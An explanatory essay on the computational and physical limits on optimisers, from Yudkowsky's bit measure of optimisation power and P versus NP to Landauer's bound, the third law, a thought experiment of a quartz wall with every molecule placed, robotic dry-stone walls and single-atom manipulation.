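# Can an optimiser reach any arrangement of matter? Computational and physical limits on hard objectives

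## What makes a target hard to hit

Writers on artificial intelligence use "optimisation" broadly, to mean steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. An optimiser is any process, person or machine that does this, such as someone packing a suitcase, a chess program or natural selection. No one needs to have the preferences in mind. Natural selection has no goals, but a biologist can rank its products by how many offspring they leave and see it produce higher-ranking ones over time. An optimiser's target is the set of outcomes that would count as success.

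Many targets are easy to describe but hard to reach, such as the shortest round trip through every town in Sweden or the strongest wall that a tonne of granite could make. A more intelligent optimiser will usually get closer than a less intelligent one, but there may be a point at which more intelligence stops helping. That possibility matters for forecasts about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Such a system might reach almost any arrangement of matter that physics allows, or the mathematics of hard problems might stop it well short of that.

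An optimiser can fail because planning takes too much computation, because it lacks information, or because physics prevents it from making or preserving the result. These failures look alike from the outside but have different remedies. A faster computer, for example, can't supply a missing measurement. The difficulty also depends on how the target is specified. An explicit target lists what goes where, such as a wall with a chosen place for every molecule. An implicit target gives only a property, such as "the strongest wall", and finding an arrangement with that property may take most of the effort.

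### Counting bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on what an optimiser has achieved. The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs an order of preference and a list of the possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

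Suppose a panel has ten switches, and someone wants as many as possible in the up position. The panel has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Only one has all ten switches up, so reaching it means hitting a one-in-1,024 target, which is 10 bits. Eleven settings have at least nine up, so a panel with nine up scores log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. A panel with five up scores only about 0.7 bits, since more than half of all settings do at least as well. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, because the target's share of all settings soon becomes very small. Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to match Shakespeare.

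The score also measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was at work, so it depends on what that person expected. A robot that tidies a room gets 11 bits if the chance of finding the room tidy without it was one in 2,048, but only one bit for the same work if the room is tidy half the time anyway.

A more serious objection is that two equally easy actions can receive very different scores. Suppose one button brings about the best possible world by the presser's own ranking, and another produces a sandwich. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first press scores an enormous number of bits and the second scores few. Whoever built and wired the first button seems to have done the real optimising, but the score still doesn't measure how hard the task was for the person who pressed it.

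Even without a magic button, a less probable target can be easier to hit. Consider two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, and in the second, they must form a music file that plays a pleasant song. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings meet the first requirement, which makes it a target of 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings meet the second, so it is a target of fewer bits. Yet the second task takes a composer, while a beginner can write a program for the first in a minute.

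Yudkowsky accepts this gap and distinguishes optimisation power from what he calls impressiveness. People who can see a short program that solves a whole family of problems judge the solutions to be no more difficult than writing the program. To its programmers, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a single feat of optimisation, but the machine itself had to search afresh in every game. A target that is hard for one searcher may be trivial for another. A reader of the essay made the related point that finding the top of a single hill takes less skill than finding the highest peak in a range, even if the two summits are equally small targets. The bit count therefore measures the size of a target but not the landscape around it, so the difficulty of the search requires a different theory.

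### Problems that grow faster than computers

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Its most familiar example is route planning, such as finding the shortest route for a delivery van that has to visit several places once each and return to where it started. With five places there are 12 different round trips, few enough for a driver to compare by hand. With ten there are 181,440, and with twenty about 6 × 10¹⁶. The table shows how long a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need under three growth rates.

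| Places (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Every route in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 2 years |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second | 140 trillion years |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years | 2 × 10⁶³ years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years | 10¹³⁹ years |

The best general algorithms for the problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n places, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That is far fewer than trying every route would take, but each new place still doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle ten more places in the same time, and one a million times faster can handle twenty more. The idea that complexity might cap a superintelligence is based on how little extra speed helps against exponential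 growth. A method with a running time like n³ would avoid that growth, but nobody has found one.

Theorists sort problems by this difference. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a time that grows as a power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class whose "yes" answers someone can check in such a time. Route planning becomes a yes-or-no problem if the question is whether a round trip of at most 500 kilometres exists. Anyone who has such a route can prove the "yes" by adding up its distances. A "no" has no such simple proof, because failing to find a short route does not show that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same.

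The line between polynomial and exponential running times is partly a convention. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on any input of practical size. Such cases have been rare enough in practice that theorists are comfortable using the line as a test of efficiency. Aaronson compares the usual gap to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

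A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof is a quick procedure that rewrites any instance of any NP problem as an instance of the problem in question, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, and so is finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates the friends problem with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Tens of thousands of such problems can be translated into each other, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

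The same theory covers mathematical proof, as the logician Kurt Gödel saw in 1956, before the theory had a name. In a letter to John von Neumann, he considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try every string of that length, but Aaronson notes that for n = 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer had tried all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Gödel pointed out that nobody had ruled out a method much faster than brute force, and that a fast enough one would replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

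### What an NP-hardness result leaves open

An NP-hardness result concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method solves every instance of the general problem, where an instance is one concrete case, such as a particular map. An optimiser only ever works on individual instances.

A famous example is the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps for n places would need a number of steps more than 7,500 digits long to solve a map of that size. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, and on 20 May 2004 they raised that lower bound to exactly the length of Helsgaun's route, which proved it the shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* puts the whole computation at about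 85 years of work for a single computer, which the team spread over many machines. This case of an NP-hard problem could therefore be solved, though that doesn't guarantee that another map of the same size could be.

Average-case difficulty, meaning difficulty on typical instances from some source, can also be far below the worst case. The 3-SAT problem is to set a large number of on-off switches so that a long list of conditions all hold, each involving three switches. It is NP-hard, yet engineers solve large instances of it with heuristics, methods that often work well but carry no guarantee. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 3-SAT algorithm with a much better worst-case guarantee than anyone had thought possible, though it gives nothing new for route planning. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says that no version of the algorithm will ever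 beat the standard heuristic in practice.

The same has happened with Gödel's problem. In 2026, AI systems found proofs of major theorems without any fast general method for finding proofs, which Fortnow admits he had failed to imagine only a few years earlier. The theorems people care about may be unusually easy instances, or the systems may exploit structure that the worst case lacks. Neither explanation helps when somebody picks the instances to be hard, as cryptographers do when they look for sources of problems whose typical members resist every known attack. So whether an optimiser can succeed reliably, with a probability close to 1 on the cases it meets, depends heavily on where those cases come from.

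A nearly optimal answer is sometimes good enough. By June 2003 the Swedish researchers knew that Helsgaun's route was within 0.01 per cent of the optimum, and a delivery firm would not have waited eleven more months to close that gap. Theorists look for a stronger guarantee, that a method's answers are always close to optimal. The approximation ratio measures how close: a route planner with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a route longer than 1.5 times the shortest. But the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for a whole range of problems, even slightly improving on a standard method's guarantee is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the conjecture. Some targets must be hit exactly, such as a key that fails if even 1 per cent of its digits are wrong.

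An optimiser can also change the problem. The dispatcher with an impossible route can hire a second van or move the depot. An engineer who needs a wall to hold back a hillside need not find the strongest possible arrangement of the available stones if concrete would do. Fortnow now asks his readers what they could do if P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means, and says that real-world examples are running out. I doubt this applies to engineering in general, since the remaining examples may be ones nobody has thought to attempt, but it does show that a hard problem can often be replaced by an easier one that serves the same purpose. This works only where the target leaves some choice about how to meet it, and a target that specifies the position of every molecule leaves none.

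### Whether P equals NP

Every claim above that a problem has no fast method rests on the assumption that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He wrote on Computational Complexity that readers should not expect AI to settle it soon.

Fortnow remained cautious even though Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs in the last week of November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he explains that this kind of computation could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a limit on it does not imply a limit on ordinary computation. Aaronson drew the opposite lesson from the same week. AI had just proved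 a lower bound on the amount of computation needed to multiply matrices, a challenge he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he reports feeling "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP is near. The two disagree about timing and about what AI can do, but both expect P and NP to turn out different.

Most computer scientists also think that NP-hard problems have no fast method. Gasarch gives two main reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Many people have looked for a fast method for an NP-hard problem and failed, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The first reason is now somewhat weaker, because people had a similar record of failing to refute three other hardness assumptions before AI overturned them in October 2026. The second still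 has weight, because refuting those three assumptions did not give fast methods for anything like all of NP.

Whether P equals NP may matter less to an optimiser than the question's fame suggests. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what nearly everyone in the field already assumes. It would leave open how hard particular or typical instances are, whether near-best answers are easier to find, and whether the problem can be changed into an easier one. A proof that P = NP would be far more surprising, but Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, point out that it need not supply a method fast enough to use. An algorithm that solved an NP-complete problem in n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would prove P = NP but be too slow for practical tasks such as planning a route.

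### Entropy and the price of erasing a bit

Even with a plan, an optimiser still has to rearrange matter, and entropy limits how it can do so. Entropy measures, here in bits, how many microscopic arrangements fit what someone knows of a system. If W equally likely arrangements fit, the entropy is log₂ W. Ten switches in unknown positions have 10 bits of entropy, and 7 once somebody has looked at three of them. A litre of water at room temperature has about 4 × 10²⁶ bits. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so an optimiser that creates order in one place has to push disorder out somewhere else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing it to the right position, without knowing its previous position, means dumping one bit of entropy, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. An optimiser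 that cared about the exact state of everything would have nowhere to put that entropy. Yudkowsky argues that optimisation is possible because preferences usually cover only a few features of the world and leave the rest, such as the photon, free to absorb the disorder.

The Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, converts that bit into a minimum quantity of heat. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to a fixed state whatever it held before, so that two possible pasts lead to the same present. The lost distinction has to go into the surroundings, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A search of 2¹⁰⁰ steps that erased one bit at each would need only about a megawatt-hour at the bound, so for the van with a hundred stops, time runs out long before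 energy does. At 2²⁰⁰ steps, however, the minimum energy equals the Sun's entire output for nearly 400,000 years. The bound applies to erasure, not to computation as such. A colder machine has a lower minimum, and one that could run its steps backwards instead of erasing its intermediate results could in principle avoid releasing most of the heat.

### Four questions for any target

An optimiser can miss a target for different reasons, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case, in the order the problems would arise.

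1. Can anyone specify the target? An explicit list may be too long for any memory to hold, and an implicit description may fail to settle which outcomes count.
2. Can the optimiser find a plan? This is where NP-hardness applies, along with all the ways around it. An explicit target may pass easily, because the list already gives the answer that a search would look for, though the order of assembly can still be a puzzle.
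3. Does it have enough information and control to carry the plan out? A perfect plan for a billiard shot is useless to a player who cannot see the table or hold the cue steady.
4. Does the result last? Heat keeps atoms moving, and an arrangement that is not the ground state, the lowest-energy arrangement of the system, may drift towards one that is. Some such arrangements survive for billions of years, as diamonds do at the Earth's surface, and others fall apart before anyone can inspect them.

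## A rock wall with every molecule in a chosen place

Suppose an optimiser has to make a wall from one cubic metre of quartz, with every molecule in a place chosen in advance. Quartz is a continuous network in which each silicon atom bonds to four oxygen atoms and each oxygen atom to two silicon atoms. It has no separate molecules, so "molecule" here means one SiO₂ unit. A cubic metre weighs about 2,650 kilograms and contains 44,100 moles of SiO₂, which is 2.7 × 10²⁸ units or 8 × 10²⁸ atoms.

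This target specifies where every molecule goes, so the optimiser only has to put each one in its place. The minimum energy needed to do this is small, even for so many molecules.

### Heat, disorder and absolute zero

At 25 °C quartz has an entropy of about 41.5 joules per mole per kelvin, or about 7 bits for each SiO₂ unit and 2 × 10²⁹ bits for the wall. At the Landauer bound, erasing those bits would release about 5.5 × 10⁸ joules of heat, or 150 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in 16 litres of petrol.

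Ordinary chemistry involves far more energy than that. *Silicon Oxide, Cristobalite, Low (SiO2)*, a data table from the US standards agency NIST, lists 908 kilojoules per mole as the heat released in making another crystal form of SiO₂. Making 44,100 moles from silicon and oxygen would therefore release about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, more than 70 times the Landauer figure.

In the same table, cristobalite's entropy falls from about 7.5 bits per unit at 25 °C to 4.8 at 200 kelvin, 2.0 at 100 kelvin and zero at absolute zero. Its atoms keep the same neighbours throughout, so the fall isn't due to a better arrangement. Nearly all the entropy comes from thermal vibration, and only cooling the wall can remove it.

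The limit here comes from the third law of thermodynamics, which says that no process can reach absolute zero in a finite number of steps. Masanes and Oppenheim (2014) quantify this limit in *A derivation (and quantification) of the third law of thermodynamics*. They assume that in a finite time a cooling machine can reach only a finite volume of its surroundings and put only a finite amount of work into them. If the surroundings consist of radiation, the temperature after time t can be no lower than a constant divided by t⁷. The volume within reach contributes a factor of t³, because disturbances travel at a limited speed. The available work contributes the remaining t⁴, because it grows in proportion to t and enters the formula to the fourth power.

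This limit only weakly restricts an optimiser that needs to get close to absolute zero but not reach it. The formula allows a tenfold lower temperature in only 1.4 times as long, though real refrigerators do much worse. But the optimiser can't reach exactly zero in finite time. Masanes and Oppenheim point out that the obstacle is the target's low entropy, not its low energy, so it applies equally to any other single microscopic state, such as one with every atom displaced by a chosen amount.

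The 150 kilowatt-hours is also only a minimum. *Landauer vs. Nernst* (Taranto, Bakhshinezhad and colleagues, 2021) shows that perfect cooling requires unlimited energy, unlimited time or unlimited "control complexity", which depends on how many different energy gaps the cooling machine has to use. Using only the Landauer minimum therefore requires unlimited time or unlimited control complexity. A machine that runs on heat alone can't reach that minimum.

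Physicists still argue about whether the third law is a separate law. Martín-Olalla (2026) argues in *Does classical thermodynamics need a third law?* that one version, Nernst's theorem about entropy near absolute zero, already follows from the second law. Walther Nernst offered a proof of this in 1912, but Einstein rejected it because nobody could run the engine it described. The answer would change how textbooks present the third law, but it would not affect whether the wall could be built.

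A workable list of positions gives each atom a site in the network and allows some movement around it, because even at absolute zero quantum mechanics would leave each atom spread over a small region. At room temperature the atoms in quartz vibrate by roughly 0.01 nanometres, while neighbouring silicon and oxygen atoms are 0.16 nanometres apart. An ordinary crystal therefore keeps nearly every atom at its site without special cooling.

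### A billion atoms a second

A machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to finish the wall, more than 180 times the age of the universe. Laboratory instruments that position single atoms are far slower. The only way to finish sooner is to run many machines at once, and 2.5 trillion could finish it in a year. If they worked side by side on one square metre, each would have a patch about 0.6 micrometres across, smaller than most bacteria. A population that started with one self-copying machine would reach 2.5 trillion after 42 doublings.

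Working faster also means getting rid of heat faster. Building a cubic metre from silicon and oxygen over a year would release about 1.3 kilowatts on average, as much as a small electric heater. Building it in an hour would release 11 megawatts, and the hot material would make errors more likely.

Crystals grow by adding many atoms at once, without machines to place them. Manufacturers grow quartz from hot, pressurised solutions at about half a millimetre a day. Over a face of one square metre, that rate would add about 5 × 10²⁰ atoms a second and produce a crystal one metre thick in five or six years. The atoms settle into a regular arrangement because it has a low energy, so the method can't produce an arrangement of the builder's choosing.

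### A short description or a very long list

A perfect quartz crystal repeats a small cell of three SiO₂ units. The shape of that cell, the positions of its nine atoms and the dimensions of the wall are therefore enough to locate every atom without listing them all. This description fits on a page, and a wall ten times larger needs only a few more digits.

It also leaves no choice about which unit goes where, because SiO₂ units with the same isotopes are identical and swapping two of them gives the same wall. An arbitrary pattern needs units that can be told apart, for example by using two stable isotopes, silicon-28 and silicon-30, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in mass. The list then has one bit for each unit, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ bits in all. Sorting an even mixture of the two isotopes into the chosen pattern takes at least 21 kilowatt-hours at the Landauer bound,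 which is again modest.

Storing the list is much harder. A memory that stored one bit per atom, with its atoms packed as densely as those in quartz, would take up a third of a cubic metre. At a thousand atoms per bit, it would take up more than 300 cubic metres. Either way, the optimiser would first have to arrange the memory, which is much the same job as arranging the wall. Delivering the instructions is also a problem, because each of the 2.5 trillion machines would need about 330 million bits every second.

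Compression rarely helps with an arbitrary pattern. Fewer than 2ᵐ binary descriptions are shorter than m bits, so there are too few to give every m-bit pattern its own. Among all patterns of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the full list. Some patterns that look random are exceptions. If a builder laid the isotopes according to the binary digits of π, for example, a short program could calculate each digit during construction.

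Yudkowsky's measure assigns 2.7 × 10²⁸ bits each to an all-silicon-28 wall, a wall encoding the digits of π and a wall with no pattern, though the amount a builder needs to know differs greatly between them.

### Errors that multiply

If each atom independently has a probability p of ending up wrong, the chance that all N atoms are right is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. With one error per million placements, a thousand-part object comes out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time, a million-part object 37 per cent of the time, and a ten-million-part object about once in 22,000 attempts. For the wall, the chance written as a decimal begins with more than 10²² zeros. A 50 per cent chance of a perfect wall would require an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻³⁰ per atom.

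The same arithmetic applies to robotic assembly on a smaller scale. *Robust 2D Assembly Sequencing via Geometric Planning with Learned Scores* (2020) scores a sequence of assembly steps by multiplying each step's chance of success when movements are slightly inaccurate. One unreliable step therefore lowers the score of the whole sequence, even if the others are reliable.

Inspection and repair can reduce the error rate much faster than better placement could. Suppose one atom in a thousand is misplaced, and each round of inspection and repair leaves one in a thousand of those errors uncorrected. Nine rounds reduce the error rate to 10⁻³⁰ per atom, which gives the wall a 92 per cent chance of being perfect. A wall a thousand times larger would need one more round. The accumulation of errors therefore adds work but does not rule the wall out.

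This depends on the rounds failing independently. If every inspector mistakes the same isotope for the other, nine inspections are no better than one. The machines also have to find an error before they build over it, because correcting an atom half a metre deep means removing and rebuilding the quartz above it.

### Keeping every atom where it is

Heat can create defects in a perfect wall after it is built. If a defect, such as an atom missing from its site, raises the energy by E, then a crystal with N atomic sites, left long enough at temperature T, will contain about N × e^(−E/kT) defects. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). The wall would then contain about a trillion defects if E were 1 eV, an average of one if E were about 1.7 eV, and practically none if E were 2 eV. Even if E were only 1 eV, cooling the wall below about −99 °C would bring the average below one.

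That formula implies no protection for the isotope pattern, because swapping a silicon-28 atom with a silicon-30 atom barely changes the energy. Heat therefore tends to mix the isotopes randomly. The pattern survives only because an atom has to cross an energy barrier to leave its site. Atoms in a solid vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, and the chance that a given vibration carries the atom over a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). The table applies both formulas to the whole wall at room temperature.

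| Energy | Defects in the wall, if each costs this much | Atoms leaving their sites, if this is the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 10¹² | 10²⁵ a second |
| 2 eV | 0.00001 | 10⁸ a second |
| 3 eV | 10⁻²² | one every 20 years |

If an atom needed 2 eV to move, each one would stay in place for about 20 trillion years on average, but the wall has so many atoms that 100 million would move every second. Quartz is probably more stable, because breaking a silicon–oxygen bond takes between 4 and 5 eV and each silicon atom has four such bonds. Heat alone should therefore disturb the pattern extremely slowly.

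Radiation can move atoms in the wall at any temperature. At sea level, about 10,000 muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the upper atmosphere, pass through each horizontal square metre every minute. Most only knock electrons loose, but now and then a particle strikes an atom hard enough to move it. Burying the wall would stop most of the muons, but the surrounding rock contains radioactive uranium and thorium, so the builders would also need very pure shielding. The wall might be perfect for a while, but guaranteeing that it stayed perfect would be much harder than building it.

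### Following a list and finding the best wall

None of these obstacles is a problem of computational complexity. A machine that follows a list places one atom per entry, so a wall with ten times as many atoms takes ten times as many steps. For a solid block, the order is simple too, since the machine can work from the bottom up, one layer at a time.

Other explicit targets can be harder to plan. An arch may collapse halfway through construction even if the finished arch would stand. *Learning to Build* (Wang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot arm that builds with blocks, notes that finding a building order that keeps a given structure standing throughout is NP-hard. The 2020 study of assembly sequences proves a similar result for finding the best order.

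Planners of robot assembly often imagine taking the finished object apart piece by piece, then reverse the steps. This works only with an explicit target. In *A Formal Framework for Robot Construction Problems*, Ahmad, Erdem and Patoglu (2019) contrast this with jobs where the robot has only a goal, such as a bridge that connects two platforms. The robot must then find both a final arrangement that stands up and a way of building it, perhaps with blocks that serve as temporary supports or counterweights.

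"The strongest wall from these stones" is a target of this second kind, and a puzzle about stacking blocks shows how hard such targets can be. The aim is to stack blocks one on top of another at the edge of a table so that they reach out as far as possible. If someone specifies the order and says which block is to stick out furthest, a single formula gives the best overhang:

overhang = w_p (2 − m_p/M_p) + the sum of w_i m_i/M_i over the blocks below p

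Here p is the block that sticks out furthest, w is half a block's width, m is its mass, and M is the mass of that block plus everything above it. Suppose a short block is 2 centimetres wide and weighs 10 grams, and a long one is 20 centimetres wide and weighs 1 gram. With the short block on top and sticking out furthest, the stack reaches 1.9 centimetres. With the long block on top, it reaches 10.9 centimetres. With the long block underneath and the short one on its inner end as a counterweight, it reaches 19.1 centimetres.

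The number of possible arrangements grows from four with two blocks to about 5 × 10¹⁹ with twenty. Gmeiner and Schulz (2026), in *Block Stacking, Airplane Refueling, and Robust Appointment Scheduling*, prove that finding the arrangement with the longest overhang is NP-hard when widths and masses vary. They start from the Partition Problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. For each number they make an ordinary block with that mass, and they add two special blocks that are very wide and light. In the best stack, one special block sticks out furthest and the other lies directly beneath it. The ordinary blocks lie either above this pair, as counterweights, or below it. If an equal split exists, the stack with the longest overhang has the same mass above the pair as below it. A fast method for finding the longest overhang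 would therefore also quickly determine whether the numbers can be split equally.

This is a worst-case result, and its worst cases need enormous blocks. If the numbers add up to 20 and the ordinary blocks are a metre wide, one special block has to be about 4,300 kilometres wide and the other more than 14,000. The Partition Problem is also hard only when the numbers have many digits. If forty stones are weighed to the nearest kilogram and have a total mass of 30 tonnes, a computer needs about a million steps to list every total that a group of them can make. So the proof does not show that the problems a mason would meet are hard, and it concerns overhang, not strength.

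Gmeiner and Schulz also give a fast method that always achieves nearly half of the largest possible overhang. If the rules forbid counterweights, another method gets arbitrarily close to the largest overhang, but nobody knows whether a fast method can find the exact maximum in that case.

### The excavator that builds dry-stone walls

Engineers at ETH Zurich have built walls from irregular stones without trying to find the best arrangement. *Autonomous Dry Stone* (Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2020) describes how a 12-tonne excavator fitted with laser scanners stacked 40 boulders, averaging about 760 kilograms, into a wall 3 metres high and 5 metres long. The designers specified the outer faces of the wall and left the position of each stone to the planning software.

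The excavator picks up each boulder and turns it in front of the scanners to record its shape. The software then compares the edges of the available stones with points along the top of the unfinished wall, which cuts more than a million possible combinations to a few thousand. Rules from masonry handbooks remove more, such as those that would stand a stone like a thin tile on the face of the wall. A physics simulation tests whether the remaining candidates would stay put. The software picks a stone that passes this test, leaves little empty space beneath it and lies close to the intended face. The computation takes about a minute per stone on a laptop. The first version sometimes needed a person to turn a stone over.

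The software plans only one stone at a time. Boulders don't squash to fit, so a small mistake in a scan can leave one resting somewhere unexpected, and the error would carry over to every stone above it. After each placement, the excavator measures where the stone has settled, and the software uses that measurement to plan the next one. The outer face of the 40-stone wall was generally within 10 centimetres of the design.

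The same approach has since produced much larger walls. *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a freestanding wall 10 metres long and 4 metres high, built from 109 boulders and pieces of concrete, and a permanent retaining wall 65.5 metres long and 6 metres high, built from 938 pieces. The freestanding wall took 17.4 minutes per piece, which Vision Systems Design's *autonomous excavator builds retaining wall* calls nearly as fast as human operators could manage. The ETH doctoral thesis *Autonomous Dry Stone* (2023) reports placement rates as fast as 12.2 minutes a stone, and walls in which stone fills about 60 per cent of the volume.

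A fixed plan for 938 stones would have been unlikely to work. If each stone had a 99 per cent chance of going exactly where the plan required, the whole plan would succeed about once in 12,000 attempts. The excavator plans afresh after every stone, so if a boulder lands in the wrong place, it can plan the next placement around it.

More recent planning software also accounts for strength. *Automated planning for the construction of laterally resistant masonry walls* (2023) describes a program that designs a two-dimensional wall of 32 stones in 10 seconds, taking into account its resistance to a sideways push. *Geometric planning for masonry wall construction with natural stones using discrete convolution* (Wang, dos Santos and Beyer, 2025) reports that a later program's designs for thicker walls matched skilled masons' walls in strength against sideways forces and in how well the stones interlocked.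 This doesn't prove that the designs are the best possible, but most clients only need a wall that is strong enough.

### How much tolerance changes the answer

Allowing a few mistakes makes the isotope pattern in the quartz wall much easier to achieve. Suppose that machines put the wrong isotope in one unit out of every thousand. The chance of a perfect pattern is then effectively zero. But if the client accepts errors in 1 per cent of the units, success is practically certain, because with so many units the share of errors will almost never stray far from one in a thousand. The builders can then skip all nine rounds of inspection.

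Allowing a few errors barely shrinks the list, however. By a standard result of information theory, a pattern with errors allowed in 1 per cent of its units still takes about 0.92 bits per unit to describe, or 2.4 × 10²⁸ bits for the wall. Allowing errors in a tenth of the units would still leave more than half of the original list to store, so memory would remain a serious obstacle.

| What counts as success | Main difficulty | Can anyone do it? |
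|---|---|---|
| Outer faces roughly within 10 cm of the design | Finding stones that fit | Yes, ETH Zurich's excavator has |
| A quartz crystal with one atom in a million out of place | Growing a large enough crystal | Perhaps; factories grow smaller ones |
| A chosen isotope pattern with 1% of units wrong | A vast list and trillions of machines | Not now, though no known law forbids it |
| The same pattern with no errors | Repair during building, then radiation | Perhaps for a short time |
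| Every atom motionless at an exact point | The third law and quantum mechanics | No |

Tolerance also lets a builder change plans. Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to build any stable structure that touches certain points and avoids certain obstacles. It completed 12 of the 14 tasks tried with real blocks. In one of the two failed tasks, which the researchers repeated six times, small errors built up over a long series of placements until the software could no longer recover. In two of the successful tasks, the blocks landed slightly differently than the simulation had predicted, and the robot finished with a different structure from the simulated one. Both would have counted as failures if the task had required an exact place for every block.

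## Atoms placed one by one in the laboratory

Physicists have moved single atoms into chosen places since 1989, and their largest structure so far involved about 40,000 atoms. They use needles, laser light or beams of electrons. For different reasons, all of these methods are far too slow and small-scale for the quartz wall.

### Dragging atoms with a needle

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. The current falls about tenfold for each extra 0.1 nanometres of distance, so a scan shows single atoms as bumps. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the needle to move atoms. They lowered it over a xenon atom on a nickel crystal until it pulled hard enough to drag the atom sideways, then raised it to let go. They spelled out "IBM" with 35 atoms and published the result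 in 1990. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* reports that this took many hours, if not days. The crystal had to stay at about 4 kelvin because xenon binds to nickel so weakly that slight warming would have scattered the atoms.

In 2016 Floris Kalff and colleagues at Delft used a needle to build a memory of about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. They started with a square grid of chlorine atoms on copper, with holes where some atoms were missing. A pulse of current from the needle makes a chlorine atom hop into a neighbouring hole, so the hole moves the other way, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. Each bit consists of one atom and one hole, and their order gives a 0 or a 1. The surrounding grid holds the atoms in place, which keeps the memory stable up to 77 kelvin. Stored at the memory's density of 502 terabits per square inch, the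 list of isotopes for the quartz wall would cover about 35,000 square kilometres, roughly the land area of the Netherlands.

A needle moves one atom at a time and can reach only the top layer. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* adds that the technique needs a high vacuum and extreme cold. Many needles could work in parallel, but each would need its own controls, and a needle that accidentally picks up an atom may stop working until someone restores its tip.

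### Atoms held by light

Laser light can hold thousands of atoms at once. An atom drifts towards the brightest point of a tightly focused beam, so the beam works as a trap, called an optical tweezer. A hologram or a sheet of tiny lenses can split one laser into thousands of these traps. The traps are weak. Sturm, Mittenbühler and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Assembly of a Defect-Free Quantum Register of 1024 Neutral-Atom Qubits*, measured traps that could hold an atom only up to an energy equivalent to 273 millionths of a kelvin. They had cooled their rubidium atoms to 17 millionths of a kelvin.

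The traps fill at random from a cloud of cold atoms. If two atoms land in one trap, the cooling light usually makes them collide and throws both out, so only about half the traps end up with an atom. *A tweezer array with 6100 highly coherent atomic qubits* (Manetsch, Nomura and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 6,139 caesium atoms caught in 11,998 traps. This was the record until June 2026, when *Trapping 11,000 Atoms in a Tweezer Array Generated by a Single Metasurface* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported about 11,000 atoms in 18,225 traps, using a patterned sheet two centimetres across to shape the light. Traps are much easier to make than to fill, and *Trapping of Single Atoms in Metasurface Optical Tweezer Arrays* (2024) describes a pattern of 360,000 traps.

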